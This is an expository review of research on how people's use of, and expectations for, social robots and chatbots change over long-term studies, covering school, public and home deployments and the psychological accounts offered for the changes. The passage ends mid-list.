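# Novelty decay and expectation drift in long-term studies of social agents

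## What novelty decay and expectation drift are

A social agent is a robot, voice assistant or chatbot that people interact with through conversation or other social behaviour. People who live with one for weeks or months often come to treat it differently than they did on the first day. They may use it less, grow fonder of it or tire of it, and change their minds about what it is for. Researchers in human-robot interaction (HRI) usually attribute the early part of this change to a novelty effect. Robohub's podcast episode *On the Novelty Effect in Human-Robot Interaction with Catharina Vesterager Smedegaard* (2019) describes the common view that something new makes people behave unusually for a while, and that they return to their ordinary behaviour as the newness wears off. Many experiments with robots record only a first meeting, so how well their results apply to long-term use depends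 on how closely a first meeting resembles later ones.

*Novelty Experience in Prolonged Interaction* (2022) gives a simple example. It draws on interviews with nine of the 17 students who took part in a six-week study of a robot kitten at a university in the American Midwest during the COVID-19 pandemic. The kitten cost about $65. It purred, meowed and moved its paws when someone stroked its back, but it could not learn. One student, who collected hers with her mother and sister, opened the box in the car and petted the kitten in her lap on the drive home while the family laughed at how loudly it meowed. Six weeks later she told an interviewer that it had "just kind of blended into the rest of my life again". Several students quickly found out everything it could do. One described a four-minute routine, more or less, that never varied, in which the kitten meowed, kneaded, meowed again and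 then purred.

Although use fell, two participants described turning to the kitten at difficult times. The student whose kitten had blended into her life remembered taking it to her desk while she worked on a stressful project and stroking it for comfort as she typed. Another had set the kitten aside after a few weeks, then caught COVID and had to isolate from her husband for ten days. She brought it into the bedroom, and it helped for the first couple of days.

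These are recollections from nine people at the end of the six weeks. The students also filled in weekly surveys, but the paper does not analyse them, so the account of the decline depends on memory. Some of the use was probably dutiful, as one student made a point of interacting with the kitten regularly because of the study. Still, the results contrast clearly with those of an earlier, shorter test, in which the same research group gave students 15 minutes or less with robot animals during exam week. Those students rated themselves happier, more relaxed and less stressed afterwards, with effects from small (0.20) to large (0.70). A test that short can measure students' first reactions but not how those reactions change over the following weeks.

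### The terms

The novelty effect is the part of a person's response to an agent that exists only because the agent is new to them. Novelty decay is the fading of that part with repeated exposure. A little notation helps here. Let R(t) be some measured response at time t, for instance minutes of use per day. Then

R(t) = B(t) + N(t),

where N is the novelty effect and B is how the person would respond at that time if the agent were already familiar. Novelty decay means that N shrinks towards zero. The trouble is that researchers observe only R. If R falls, N may have faded, but B may also have fallen because the agent kept making mistakes or because the school term ended. If R stays level, N may have faded all the same, under cover of a B that grew as people learned to use the thing properly. A drop in use is therefore weak evidence of novelty decay by itself, and steady use is weak evidence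 against it.

N can also come back. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026), a three-week study of blind people with a navigation robot, reviews research on large displays and virtual-reality teaching and finds that novelty effects are strongest just after a system's introduction and again after a modification. Each time, they tend to surge and then settle. Users of software that changes every few weeks may therefore never reach a long stretch with N near zero.

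Expectation drift is change over time in what a user believes the agent can do and wants it to be. The expectation gap is the difference between what the user expects and what the agent does at a given moment. The gap can close because the user comes to expect less or because the agent gets better, but only the first is drift. The gap can also open while the agent stays the same, for example if a user who once wanted a kitchen timer starts to want company.

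People's beliefs about what a robot can do and their wishes for it can also change independently. *An in-situ participatory approach for assistive robots* (Gebellí and Ros, 2025) describes a robot that patrolled a hospital ward for elderly patients in Spain for two months. It could not hold a conversation, so it is a borderline social agent. Staff had helped design it and knew it was a prototype, but they still asked for a greeting at the bedroom door, deliveries of medication and juice, and video calls.

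Users form expectations before any interaction, often from the agent's looks. Baraka, Alves-Oliveira and Ribeiro (2019), in *An extended framework for characterizing social robots*, cite findings that people see robots more positively when a robot's body matches its abilities. They also report a suggestion that people may accept a robot seal more easily than a robot cat because few people know how a seal behaves. In the kitten study, one student with three cats at home had expected more catlike behaviour and felt let down, which fits this suggestion.

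### Use, liking, expectations and benefit

A single measure of engagement (how much and how attentively people use an agent) can't describe the whole relationship. *I Can See it in Your Eyes* (2021) had participants play a game with a robot in three sessions. Their scores changed a great deal from session to session (partial eta squared, a measure of how much of the variation is associated with the session, was 0.48), but their involvement with the robot showed no detectable change (0.014). Three sessions may be too few for involvement to change, but tracking only scores would have led to a different conclusion about repeated contact than tracking only involvement.

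Repeated sessions can affect the same person in opposing ways. *Participant Perceptions of a Robotic Coach Conducting Positive Psychology Exercises* (2022) reports on people who did wellbeing exercises with a robot over several sessions. One participant felt better prepared as the sessions went on but also reflected less, because the robot's next move had become easy to guess. This was a real loss because the exercise was meant to prompt reflection, but a usability questionnaire would probably have recorded the robot's predictability as a gain.

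The results for the hospital robot are less clear. It often got stuck and raised false alarms, yet staff's scores for usage and usability did not fall significantly over the two months. Gebellí and Ros sorted the users into five types, including the "disillusioned high-adopter", who keeps using the robot after losing faith in it. Staff and patients said they felt safer with the robot around, although it had made few successful interventions, and Gebellí and Ros call this a placebo effect. They acknowledge that weekly questionnaires may have prompted people to use the robot and that the hospital's management backed the project. One member of staff used it "because we have to". Steady use under those conditions is weak evidence that people liked the robot.

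Gebellí and Ros found that how well staff thought they understood the robot diverged from how well they did on a test of that understanding. They suspect that long exposure makes people overconfident. Expectation drift therefore does not always make people's expectations more accurate, even as they grow more familiar with an agent.

### Four accounts of the change

Psychology offers several explanations for why a response changes with repetition. They predict different curves, and more than one can apply to the same person at once.

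**Habituation** is a weakening response to a repeated stimulus. *Habituation to pain*, a review of research on pain, gives the definition that Rankin and colleagues settled on in 2009, which rules out cases where the sense organs or muscles are merely tired. The decline may be linear or exponential. In the exponential case the response after n exposures is

R(n) = F + (S − F)e^(−kn),

where S is the starting level, F the floor and k the speed of decline. The curve drops steeply and then flattens. One of the kitten students described just this shape, a downward slope that "probably sort of leveled off".

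Other signs of habituation are more useful for distinguishing it from disappointment. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* lists them for rewards that a subject works to obtain. The response recovers at least partly when the stimulus is removed. The decline gets faster or deeper after several rounds of exposure and rest. More frequent exposure also makes the decline faster or deeper, and the recovery faster. If people respond to social agents in the same way, a daily user should tire sooner than a weekly one, and an agent should regain some of its appeal after a month without use. The student who went back to her kitten during quarantine fits this last prediction, but she was also lonely, which would be enough to explain her return.

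Applying habituation to social agents is an analogy, and it is weaker for agents whose behavior varies, because habituation concerns a repeated stimulus. The kitten's four-minute routine is highly repetitive, while a chatbot built on a large language model rarely gives the same answer twice. Its tone might still repeat, or its way of ending every reply with a question. *RoboCafé in the Open* (2026), on a robot in long-term public use, points out that much of the research on long deployments predates conversation of this kind. Older decline curves may well describe simple robots better than they describe current ones.

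**The mere-exposure effect** is the tendency to like something more because it has become familiar. If it holds, liking should rise with repeated contact even if the agent never improves. When de Graaf and colleagues placed 70 robots in homes, evaluations fell before they rose; Gebellí and Ros cite this study as a case of mere exposure. Habituation weakens a person's response to something, whereas mere exposure increases their liking for it, so the two can occur together. Someone may stop noticing a hall clock and still be sorry to see it go. A person may therefore use an agent less while growing fonder of it, and a study that measures only use or only affection will miss this combination.

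**Expectation and confirmation** is an idea from research on consumer satisfaction. People compare what an agent does with what they expected, are disappointed or pleased by the difference, and then adjust their expectations. The kitten study has clear cases of both reactions to the same $65 toy, labelled "overhyped" and "surpassed". Students who had seen videos of Boston Dynamics robots, or who thought the kitten might walk or learn, were underwhelmed when they opened the box. Others had expected white plastic and were delighted to find fur.

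With expectation drift, interest changes when users discover what the agent can or can't do, whereas habituation depends on the number of exposures. If a big promise proves false on the first evening, interest drops sharply, then levels off or partly recovers as the user settles for less. If the user first needs a missing function after two months, the drop comes then. An expectation that hasn't yet been disproved can even sustain interest. One student kept hoping that the kitten was "some kind of learning machine" and would do something new, and had not quite given up by the end of the study. Gebellí and Ros think this kind of recalibration is slow, and that their two-month study was too short for it to finish.

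The fourth account separates **liking**, the pleasure an experience gives, from **wanting**, the drive to seek it again. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, trace the two to different brain processes. In their theory, dopamine systems make people want drugs and other rewards but don't produce the pleasure. In some vulnerable people, drugs make those systems lastingly more sensitive, so wanting grows but liking does not. *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* adds that the two usually rise and fall together, and gives addiction as the main example of when they do not.

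This account predicts that use or craving will rise while enjoyment stays level or falls. None of the other three predicts that combination. It also has the most worrying implications, since a company that tracked only usage would mistake the pattern for success. But the theory comes from research on drugs, and whether social agents can produce the same split has to be tested. A four-week trial of relationship-seeking AI (models that behave as if they want a personal bond) has examined the question for chatbots. Rising use with flat or falling enjoyment would not prove the theory, because people also keep using things they no longer enjoy out of habit, or because their boss is keen, as on the Spanish ward. To show wanting without liking, a researcher has to measure the wish to return and cannot infer it from hours of use alone.

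### Noise or information

Most HRI researchers have treated novelty as a nuisance. In 2005 Kidd and Breazeal advised colleagues worried about it to let participants interact with the robot a little before collecting data. Smedegaard (2022), in *Novelty Knows No Boundaries*, objects to treating novelty as noise for the researcher to reduce.

Smedegaard argues that something feels novel only when it interrupts a person's ordinary understanding of what is going on, which she calls disrupted sense-making. Most new things, such as a cup someone has never drunk from, don't do this. Often the disruption is small, and a person can resolve it by adding to what they already know. Social robots, she argues, disrupt something deeper, because people class the same robot as both living and non-living, categories that normally exclude each other. How people deal with this confusion is therefore part of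 what the field ought to study. Some of the interpretations they reach in the first weeks will last, and some will vanish. Nobody can yet say which, so a researcher who discards the early data may be discarding the beginnings of the lasting response.

This argument is partly right. If a robot unsettles categories as basic as alive and not alive, a few minutes of warm-up are unlikely to settle them. But that does not make a short test sufficient. A hospital deciding whether to keep a robot for three years needs to know B, and for that purpose N is a bias, even if it interests psychologists. Both sides could accept this, since they disagree mostly about what the data are for.

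Smedegaard also complains that researchers mean different things by the word. Some use "novelty" for surprise, others for unfamiliarity, or for whatever departs from routine. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne was already objecting to such mixtures in the 1960s. The kitten study tries to bring some order by dividing novelty into kinds:

- *Imagined novelty* comes from what a person pictures before meeting the agent.
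- *Technology novelty* comes from working out what the agent is and does.
- *Relational novelty* comes from other people's reactions to it, real or supposed.

The last of these is the least familiar, but the interviews illustrate it well. One student unpacked her kitten in front of her boyfriend, who asked "is that all it does", and her enthusiasm fell a little further with each round of the study. Another took hers to a six-year-old niece whose father is allergic to cats, and the girl loved it. When visitors asked about a kitten called Meatball, explaining it was fun again. *Novelty Experience in Prolonged Interaction* concludes that novelty is renewable, that other people can restore or reduce it, and that it doesn't end after a fixed number of weeks. On this view, the smooth exponential is an idealisation, and curves from real households should be jagged.

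However, that conclusion depends partly on wording. The paper acknowledges that, after the early days, what participants described as novelty amounted to interest, the opposite of boredom. If novelty just means interest, a lively visitor can renew it. Under the narrower definition, novelty is the response that exists *only because the agent is new to the person*, and a visit changes the company without making Meatball any newer to its owner. The observation still matters for anyone reading a usage curve, since a rise in use in week five may have come from a guest.

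### How long "long-term" is

No agreed number of days makes a study long-term. In *Long-term interactions with social robots*, Matheus, Ramnauth and colleagues (2025) reviewed 120 studies from 2003 to 2023 and accepted those in which the same users met a robot for more than three sessions across three consecutive days. Read literally, four sessions in three days would qualify, whereas studies in homes can run for half a year. A low threshold makes sense for a review of a whole field, but it means readers can infer almost nothing from the label "long-term" about whether the novelty had worn off. One kitten owner thought a new device loses its appeal after a couple of days, while another was still talking to the kitten a lot after a week and a half.

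Baxter, Kennedy and colleagues, in *From Characterising Three Years of HRI to Methodology and Reporting Recommendations* (2016), prefer to call an interaction long-term once it has outlasted the novelty effect. When that happens depends on the robot, what it does and where it does it. They acknowledge that this variable threshold makes studies hard to compare, and suggest measuring familiarity directly, for example from where people look and how they speak. This definition is better in principle, but applying it requires a measure of N, which nobody observes directly. A more modest step is to report time in full. Baraka and colleagues separate the timespan of an interaction from the duration and frequency of encounters. These distinctions matter because habituation should reduce novelty differently over ten sessions in a week than over ten sessions in a year.

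Few HRI studies have included repeated sessions of any kind. Baxter and colleagues read all 101 full papers from the field's main conference, also called HRI, for 2013 to 2015. Of the 96 papers that contained a study, only 5 had more than one interaction per user, a figure Gebellí and Ros also cite.

| Year | Papers with a study | More than one session |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 25 | 0 |
| 2014 | 31 | 1 |
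| 2015 | 40 | 4 |
| Total | 96 | 5 |

About 95% of the studies rested on a single session. Three quarters took place in a laboratory, and 39 of the 96 drew their participants from universities. Baxter and colleagues note that longer studies may appear in journals or at other conferences, and Matheus and colleagues did find 120 of them, roughly six a year. The count is reliable for what it covers, but it covers only one conference over three years, more than a decade ago, so the 5% of studies with more than one session can't be taken as the figure for HRI in 2026.

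*RoboCafé in the Open* finds that few studies of robots in everyday settings follow the same individuals over repeated visits. Most still look at isolated encounters or pool interactions across different people. Pooling can hide novelty decay. If a robot in a shopping centre meets new people every day, total interest can hold steady for a year even if every visitor is bored by the third visit.

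## Field observation of robots in schools and public places

This is less of a problem in schools, because the same children pass the robot every day. In the early 2000s, researchers in Japan and California began putting robots in schools and nurseries for weeks or months and recording how children's interest changed.

### Robovie in two Japanese schools

Kanda and Ishiguro (2005), in the *Proceedings of the Symposium on Robot Companions*, describe two trials of Robovie, a humanoid robot that could shake hands, hug, sing and play rock-paper-scissors. In the shorter trial, two Robovies stood for nine school days in a corridor between three sixth-grade classrooms. The 109 pupils, aged 11 and 12, could play with them during breaks and hear some simple English. Each child wore a name badge with a wireless tag that let the robots log who was nearby.

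On the first day, children pushed one another to reach the front and talked loudly to the robots. The crowd soon thinned, but somebody was nearly always there for the rest of that week. Fewer children came in the second week, and towards the end the robots were alone half the time. The children who still came played much as they had before, so researchers who looked only at how children played, and not at how many came, would have missed the decline.

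Kanda's team thought the children lost interest because the robots' first impact had raised their expectations unreasonably high, and the crowd around each robot then overwhelmed its limited ability to respond. This is plausible, but attendance records can't confirm it, because habituation would also have reduced the number of children who came. However, habituation predicts some recovery after a weekend away, and the robots suddenly stood idle more often when the second week began.

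The children also took a listening test on six English phrases that the robots used. Their rate of correct answers improved by less than 10%. In a combined analysis with first-graders at the same school, the time a child spent with the robots in the first week did not predict improvement, but time in the second week did, with a small effect (d = 0.33). The second-week result may only reflect that children who kept coming after the crowd had gone were keener on English.

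For a longer trial at another school, the team redesigned Robovie to hold children's attention. Kanda, Sato and colleagues (2007), in *A Two-Month Field Trial in an Elementary School*, set out three principles:

- The robot called children by name.
- It showed more behaviours to children who had played with it more, so that it seemed to be developing.
- It confided "personal matters" to children who had spent a long time with it.

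According to Kanda and Ishiguro, a new child saw at most ten of the robot's hundred behaviours, while a child who had played with it for more than 180 minutes could see them all. After two hours of play the robot would tell a child that it liked chattering, and after nine hours that it liked the Hanshin Tigers, a baseball team. It was available for only 30 minutes after lunch on 32 days, 16 hours in all, so a child had to spend more than half of that time with it to hear about the Tigers.

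For the first two weeks, at least one child from the class of 37 was almost always with the robot. From the third week to the seventh, about ten children came each day, and more when it rained, but the numbers gradually fell. In the fourth week, the robot's secrets became popular. One girl told a friend that the robot would reveal a secret to anyone who played with it for long enough, and another child demanded one. At the start of the eighth week, the teacher told the class that the robot would leave at the end of the ninth. More children gathered around it, and they listed its secrets on the blackboard, but the number who played with it did not rise.

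Interest lasted for weeks, compared with days in the corridor trial. Kanda and Ishiguro credit the new design, but the trials also differed in many other ways.

| | Shorter trial | Longer trial |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 109, aged 11–12 | 37, aged 10–11 |
| Robots | 2 | 1 |
| Place | Corridor | Classroom |
| Days with the robot | 9 | 32 |
| Features meant to sustain interest | None | Names, new behaviours, secrets |

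There were about 55 children per robot in the corridor and 37 in the classroom. Children in the classroom may have had a better chance of a proper turn, which could have reduced early disappointment regardless of what the robot confided. In their account of the longer trial, Kanda and colleagues conclude that the robot continued interacting with "many children" for two months, while Kanda and Ishiguro write of lasting relationships with some of them. Kanda and Ishiguro's more cautious wording fits the attendance better. They expected adding more behaviours to keep working, but remarked that this approach was "gradually falling into the region of art rather than engineering".

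### A predictable robot among toddlers

Researchers at a 2004 workshop spoke of a "10-hour barrier", meaning that users typically lost interest in the commercial robots of the time after spending less than ten hours in total with them. In *Socialization between toddlers and robots at an early childhood education center*, Tanaka, Cicourel and Movellan (2007) examined whether a robot could get past this barrier. They also came closer than Kanda's team to testing a cause, because they changed the robot's behaviour partway through the study and then changed it back.

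QRIO, a 23-inch humanoid prototype from Sony, spent 45 sessions, averaging 50 minutes each, in a nursery classroom at the University of California, San Diego, between March and July 2005. The class had about a dozen children under two, who could go to another room or the playground at any time. To measure the quality of interaction, the researchers showed videos of 15 randomly chosen sessions to five students who did not know the purpose of the study. Each student turned a dial while watching to rate the interaction from moment to moment.

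The robot QRIO had an impressive repertoire, but at first it did not seem to respond to anyone, and it often waved at children who had already left. From the 11th session, the researchers had it giggle as soon as someone touched its head, which made clear to the children that it was reacting to them. The quality of interaction rose steadily over the first 27 sessions. QRIO was present for more than 22 hours in those sessions, although no single child would have spent all of that time with it.

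For the next 15 sessions the researchers made the robot highly predictable, and interaction quality fell steeply. In six of those sessions QRIO danced to the same song 20 times in a row, with ten-second pauses. Ratings fell from one session to the next and also within each session, where the decline was roughly exponential with a time constant of 3.5 minutes. This pattern is consistent with habituation, and it means that half of the eventual decline within a session occurred in about two and a half minutes. A dance that was expensive to choreograph held the children's interest no better than a simple program that moved the robot in response to motion in front of its cameras. When the researchers restored the full repertoire for the last three sessions, quality returned to its earlier level.

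Time alone can't explain this pattern, because the children had known QRIO for about six weeks when quality began to fall and even longer when quality recovered. Predictability is the best candidate explanation, but the robot's behavior was also less varied when it was predictable, so the study can't separate the two effects. Restoring the old repertoire after weeks of dancing was also a change, and novelty effects can surge after a change. Three sessions are too few to show whether the recovery would have lasted.

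The rise over the first 27 sessions is harder to interpret, because children of that age develop fast and their teachers were teaching them to be careful with the robot. The children's treatment of two toys in the same room helps a little. They ignored a teddy bear throughout, although children had often hugged it in earlier observations. They hugged a lifeless toy robot that looked like QRIO many times at first and far less later, while hugs for QRIO increased. If the toddlers had merely become more affectionate with age, hugs for the toy robot should have risen too. The comparison is imperfect, since Tanaka and colleagues think that children hugged the toy robot as a substitute for QRIO. The researchers also found that the pattern of where children touched QRIO was uncorrelated with where they touched one another in the first session, but nearly identical to it by the last.

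Throughout the study, an operator sent the robot a brief instruction about every two minutes. Tanaka and colleagues think this help mattered little, because it mostly added variety while QRIO was idle, turned it towards the middle of the room and kept it from bumping into things. They conclude that the robot was almost ready to work alone. But their own experiment suggests that children need variety, so the operator may have contributed more than they think.

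Later papers sometimes cite the QRIO work as evidence of fading interest. *Feeding the Coffee Habit* (Lim, Robb and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier report on the dance sessions as showing a loss of interest over time, followed by an improvement near the end. This fairly describes the last 18 sessions but leaves out the earlier 27, in which the interaction got better.

### A robot tutor in Sweden

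Older children in a Swedish primary school responded to a robot tutor a little less over time, but most kept responding. *Robots Tutoring Children* (Serholt and Barendregt, 2016) followed pupils aged 10 to 13 over three and a half months. The tutor, the upper half of a small humanoid Nao robot fixed to a large touchscreen table, taught map reading to one child at a time. Sessions lasted 10 to 40 minutes. The analysis covers the 30 of 43 children who completed at least three map sessions.

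Serholt and Barendregt filmed how each child reacted when the robot greeted them, praised something they had done well last time and asked whether they were ready to begin. They did not ask the children whether they liked the robot. The researchers coded the 225 reactions for gaze, facial expression, speech and gesture, and counted looking at the robot's face, smiling, answering and nodding as signs of social engagement.

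Reactions to the greeting declined slowly in every category over the three sessions. Reactions to the question declined less, and a typical child still looked up, said yes and nodded slightly. Praise, which began only in the second session, drew fewer smiles and words in the third, but about as much eye contact and slightly more gestures. Novelty decay in the study therefore depended on what the robot had just said. A greeting needs little response, and by the third session many children seemed more eager to start the task. Serholt and Barendregt point out that this may not be a bad thing in a tutor, since too much attention to the robot could interfere with learning.

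The researchers had told the children that the robot could not understand speech, but some still talked to it. One said, "I know you can't hear me, but I'm talking to you anyway." A few others, mainly 13-year-olds, went from very lively interaction to ignoring the robot completely, which Serholt and Barendregt attributed to disappointment at what it could not do. The average is misleading here because the slight general decline includes these few children who lost interest altogether. Expectation drift would produce such abrupt changes, but the researchers inferred the disappointment rather than measuring expectations before and after.

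Three sessions is also one fewer than the minimum that Matheus and colleagues set for a long-term study, and children had time to regain some interest in the weeks between sessions.

### What customers say and what they do

Adults in public places can choose whether to interact with a robot, which makes their behaviour informative, but they may not complete the questionnaires. Lim and colleagues had this problem with Robo-Barista, a robot with a talking head that took orders for free coffee in a university common room in Edinburgh for six weeks. It recognised customers by their loyalty cards, suggested their usual drink and tried not to repeat topics of small talk. Fifty-three people signed up, but only 21 completed both the first and last questionnaires.

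Among those 21, negative attitudes towards robots barely changed from start to end (2.39 to 2.40 on a five-point scale). This tells us little about novelty decay. The scale covers robots in general, and Lim and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that it measures a stable trait. They had planned to ask for views of this particular robot after every third coffee, which would have been more useful, but they received only 12 such questionnaires from 8 people, too few to show how those views changed over time.

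In written comments, 29% of the 21 customers wanted less repetition, even though the robot adapted to each of them. One complained that it kept suggesting an extra shot of coffee and wondered whether they always looked tired. Still, 71% said they would go on using the robot, and 18 of the 21 chose "a tool to perform tasks" as the best description of what it was to them. The coffee was free, which may partly explain their willingness to continue. About a quarter mentioned this as a reason for using the robot, and one person would probably stop if the coffee were no longer free.

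In an Amsterdam supermarket, customers' survey answers did not match their behaviour, according to Hindriks, van de Sanden and colleagues (2024) in *Waarom hebben sociale robots in de supermarkt (nog) geen succes als wijnadviseur?*. Pepper, a humanoid robot 120 cm tall, stood beside the wine shelves for three weeks, where it asked customers about their preferences and suggested three bottles. The 131 users who filled in a short survey gave it an average of 3.81 out of 5, with 3.77 for usefulness and 3.94 for trustworthiness.

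Hindriks and colleagues also watched 1,396 customers, of whom 265 used the robot and another 582 stopped to look without using it. Of the 222 people who bought wine, 151 (68%) took their bottle without stopping at the robot, and 44 (20%) had used it. About five in six users bought no wine. The researchers conclude that curiosity drove most of the use.

The survey may have been accurate about the people who answered it, but they were fewer than one in ten of the customers observed. All of them had chosen to try the robot, and most users had not come for wine. Their view that the robot was useful is therefore weak evidence of whether wine buyers needed it. Low use by wine buyers does not prove a novelty effect either, because most of them already knew which bottle they wanted and the shop was small and cramped. Even a familiar robot might have had few users there. The study suggests that novelty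 attracted people, but it did not track individual customers over repeated visits, so it does not show that the attraction faded.

### A café robot with a language model

All of these robots relied largely on behaviour that programmers had prepared in advance. Robovie had about 300 sentences, recognised about 50 words and chose its next routine by fixed rules, so a child could exhaust its repertoire. If people tire of robots mainly because the robots run out of things to say, a language model ought to hold their interest longer, because it composes a new reply each time.

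*RoboCafé in the Open* studied a robot arm that made coffee at a kiosk in a university building and talked with customers through GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Over 12 days, the robot took 148 orders from 108 people. Fifteen of them came back, for a total of 40 return visits. The researchers identified returning customers from video and counted how many utterances the robot answered during each order.

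The median number of answered utterances fell from 6 on first visits to 0.5 on return visits, and the share of visits with at least one exchange fell from 84.3% to half. Most returning coffee customers did not come back to talk to the robot, even though it could in principle have said something new every time.

This apparent steep novelty decay rests on a comparison with several weaknesses. Three customers made 22 of the 40 return visits, so the figure for returns largely reflects their habits. The robot also had one mode in which it made small talk and another in which it kept to the order and ignored remarks that did not seem meant for it. Because of technical problems, the only usable days in the third week were in the second mode. Return visits necessarily come later, so some of the drop may have occurred because the robot itself had become less chatty. The overlap between mode and time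 also affects the number of orders, which had a median of 13.5 on small-talk days and 8 on the others.

The robot also dealt poorly with returning visitors. It identified people by the email address they typed, and it recognised only 16 of the 40 returns. One regular entered different gibberish each time and was greeted as a newcomer at every visit. Another told the robot to stop talking and turned its speaker off. So for most regulars, the study tested a robot that could talk freely but did not recognise them. The study can't show whether a robot with a working memory would have kept them talking, and the answer may differ for stronger models.

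Orders placed in a group had a median of 8 answered utterances, compared with 2 for people on their own. If the regulars tended to come alone, their count would be lower even if their interest in the robot had not changed. Sixth-graders who met Robovie in the corridor spent 72% of their time with the robots in the company of friends. When one child in a group gets bored, the others may leave too, so 109 children do not provide 109 independent measurements of boredom.

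### Observation without a comparison group

A field observation can refute a general claim. For example, QRIO's first 27 sessions show that toddlers do not inevitably tire of a robot within a few weeks. Field observation also captures things that nobody planned to measure, such as the secrets on the blackboard or the hand on the volume knob, and researchers can often learn more from these about what people want from a robot than from the questionnaire.

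Field observation is much weaker at identifying causes. Researchers can observe R(t), but not its two components, the novelty effect N(t) and the baseline B(t). Children went to Robovie when it rained, and also when their teacher announced that it was leaving. A researcher who arrived in the robot's eighth week at the school and hadn't heard about the announcement would have recorded growing interest without knowing why.

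One remedy is to introduce the robot to similar groups at different times. Suppose one class meets it in September and another in November. In November both classes have the same weather and the same version of the robot, and

R_new(t) − R_familiar(t) ≈ N_new(t) − N_familiar(t).

If the novelty has worn off for the September class, the difference between that class and the newcomers is roughly the newcomers' novelty effect. This holds only if the classes are otherwise alike and familiarity has not also changed B, for instance because the September class has learned to use the robot better. Cafés already allow a rough version of this comparison, since newcomers and regulars order on the same days. But customers choose whether to become regulars, and the 15 who returned to RoboCafé may have differed from the other 93 from the beginning.

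Kanda's team acknowledged that they had not compared Robovie with an ordinary computer game for teaching English, so their trial can't show whether the children needed a robot to learn the six phrases.

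## Robots placed in homes for months or years

People with a robot at home can use it whenever they like or put it away and forget about it, without a teacher scheduling its use or a crowd gathering around it. Home placements therefore come closer than school trials to showing whether and how people choose to use a robot. But researchers can rarely watch, so they mostly depend on what households tell them.

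### Seventy rabbit robots

In one of the larger home studies of a social robot, *Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes*, de Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk (2016) placed 70 Karotz robots with users for up to six months and collected questionnaires and interviews at six points. Karotz, a rabbit-shaped robot 30 cm tall with a permanent internet connection, took voice commands, moved its ears, read out the news and weather, played the radio, gave reminders and spoke random phrases to seem more alive. People's evaluations of it dropped at first, then rose with longer use.

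The researchers consider this consistent with the mere-exposure effect, but that effect does not by itself explain the initial drop, which disappointed expectations explain better. The later rise also has at least two other possible explanations. Households could install applications and change settings, so the robot may have suited them better at six months than when they unpacked it, in which case B rose. People who disliked the robot also tended to leave the study, which raises the average even if nobody changes their mind. Comparing each remaining participant's early and late scores would rule out the second explanation but not the first.

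People's priorities also changed. Before adopting the robot, they focused on whether they would be able to use it (their "control beliefs"), which they judged from experience with other technology. After adoption, they focused on how useful, enjoyable and attractive the robot was, and on its social presence, the sense of being with somebody.

In her 2015 doctoral thesis, *Living with robots*, de Graaf found that people were more willing to accept a home robot if they expected it to behave less sociably. They were also reluctant to form a relationship with a robot and denied that they would. After living with one, some acknowledged that they had formed a relationship of some kind. Because of this expectation drift, a designer who relied on a survey of future users might remove features that some of them would later value. Others never warmed to the robot's social behaviour, so the opposite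 mistake is also possible.

### Six phases of acceptance

To follow these changes in detail, de Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk (2017), in *A phased framework for long-term user acceptance of interactive technology*, analysed 97 interviews with 21 of the participants, one from each household. They divided acceptance into six phases and timed the interviews to when they expected each phase to begin.

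The **expectation** phase comes before the robot arrives. Participants tried to imagine living with it and compared it to things they already knew, such as a media player or an alarm clock. One 31-year-old man hoped it would give him information he normally looked up on his computer, so he could stay in his seat.

In the **encounter** phase, people meet the robot and can check their expectations for the first time. On the day it arrived, participants talked more about its possible benefits than at any other point. A few already had trouble, including one woman who could not get it to give her the weather forecast.

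Two weeks later, in the **adoption** phase, people were trying out applications and showing the robot to visitors. They still ran into errors, but now mostly because the robot did not work very well and less because they were beginners. They also changed their own behaviour to suit the robot. One man found it annoying at night until he learned to keep it quiet.

In the **adaptation** phase, at one month, most participants said the novelty had begun to fade. A 57-year-old woman described her early astonishment and added, "that is just a habituation process". Participants also adjusted the robot to their tastes, some by programming it to greet them at certain times and others by cutting its social features to a minimum.

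By two months, in the **integration** phase, the robot no longer surprised people and the novelty had gone completely. They had picked their favourite functions and used them at much the same times each day. One mother said "It becomes normal", explaining that she was no longer fully conscious of it.

In the **identification** phase, the robot becomes a personal object and its owner grows attached to it. At six months, most of the remaining participants said they would miss the robot, and a 24-year-old woman compared it to a pet. Most of those who talked about its benefits valued its sociability more than its practical uses, which surprised the researchers. But one student had come to see it as a toy that "at a certain point" becomes boring.

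The researchers coded 1,663 remarks about people's experiences. The table shows how the share of remarks on four subjects changed.

| Phase | Time | People interviewed | Exploring | Familiarity | Routines | Attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 2 weeks before | 21 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Encounter | First day | 21 | 13% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Adoption | 2 weeks | 18 | 21% | 2% | 0% | 1% |
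| Adaptation | 1 month | 17 | 15% | 13% | 2% | 2% |
| Integration | 2 months | 13 | 7% | 21% | 10% | 2% |
| Identification | 6 months | 7 | 1% | 22% | 9% | 8% |

These figures are shares of what people talked about, so they do not measure how strongly anyone felt. The interviewers also asked different questions in different phases, so some of the match between the phases and the answers came from the questions themselves. The rise in attachment is based on about 16 remarks from seven people, all of whom had kept using the robot when others gave up. De Graaf and colleagues concluded that even this group had not fully reached the identification phase, since its members still talked mostly about familiarity, personal settings and everyday use. The researchers describe the phases as analytic concepts that can overlap, repeat or occur in a different order.

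The interviews support a distinction between losing novelty and forming a habit. The novelty effect ended after about two months, but most participants had not yet settled into sustained use. De Graaf and colleagues compare this with research on habits in general, in which people took 66 days on average to establish a new behaviour, from 18 days for drinking a daily glass of water to 254 for doing 50 push-ups after morning coffee. If both findings apply to robots, there may be a period of weeks after the novelty wears off and before using the robot becomes a habit.

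### Why people gave up

The number of people interviewed fell by three in the first two weeks, one more by the end of the first month, four in the second month and six over the next four months. Some of those no longer interviewed may have kept using the robot, but de Graaf and colleagues attribute dropout to the gap between what people expected and what the robot did.

Eight of the 14 departures came in the first two months, a rate of about 21% of the remaining participants per month. Over the next four months, the rate was about 14% per month. People left more slowly once the novelty had gone, but a study that stopped at two months would have missed the other six departures.

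De Graaf, Ben Allouch and Van Dijk (2017), in *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?*, collected reasons for refusal and abandonment from the whole study of 70 robots. Cagiltay, White and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factors that Shape Children's Long Term Engagement*, summarise those reasons for three groups:

- *Resisters*, who did not want the robot in the first place, mentioned language and privacy.
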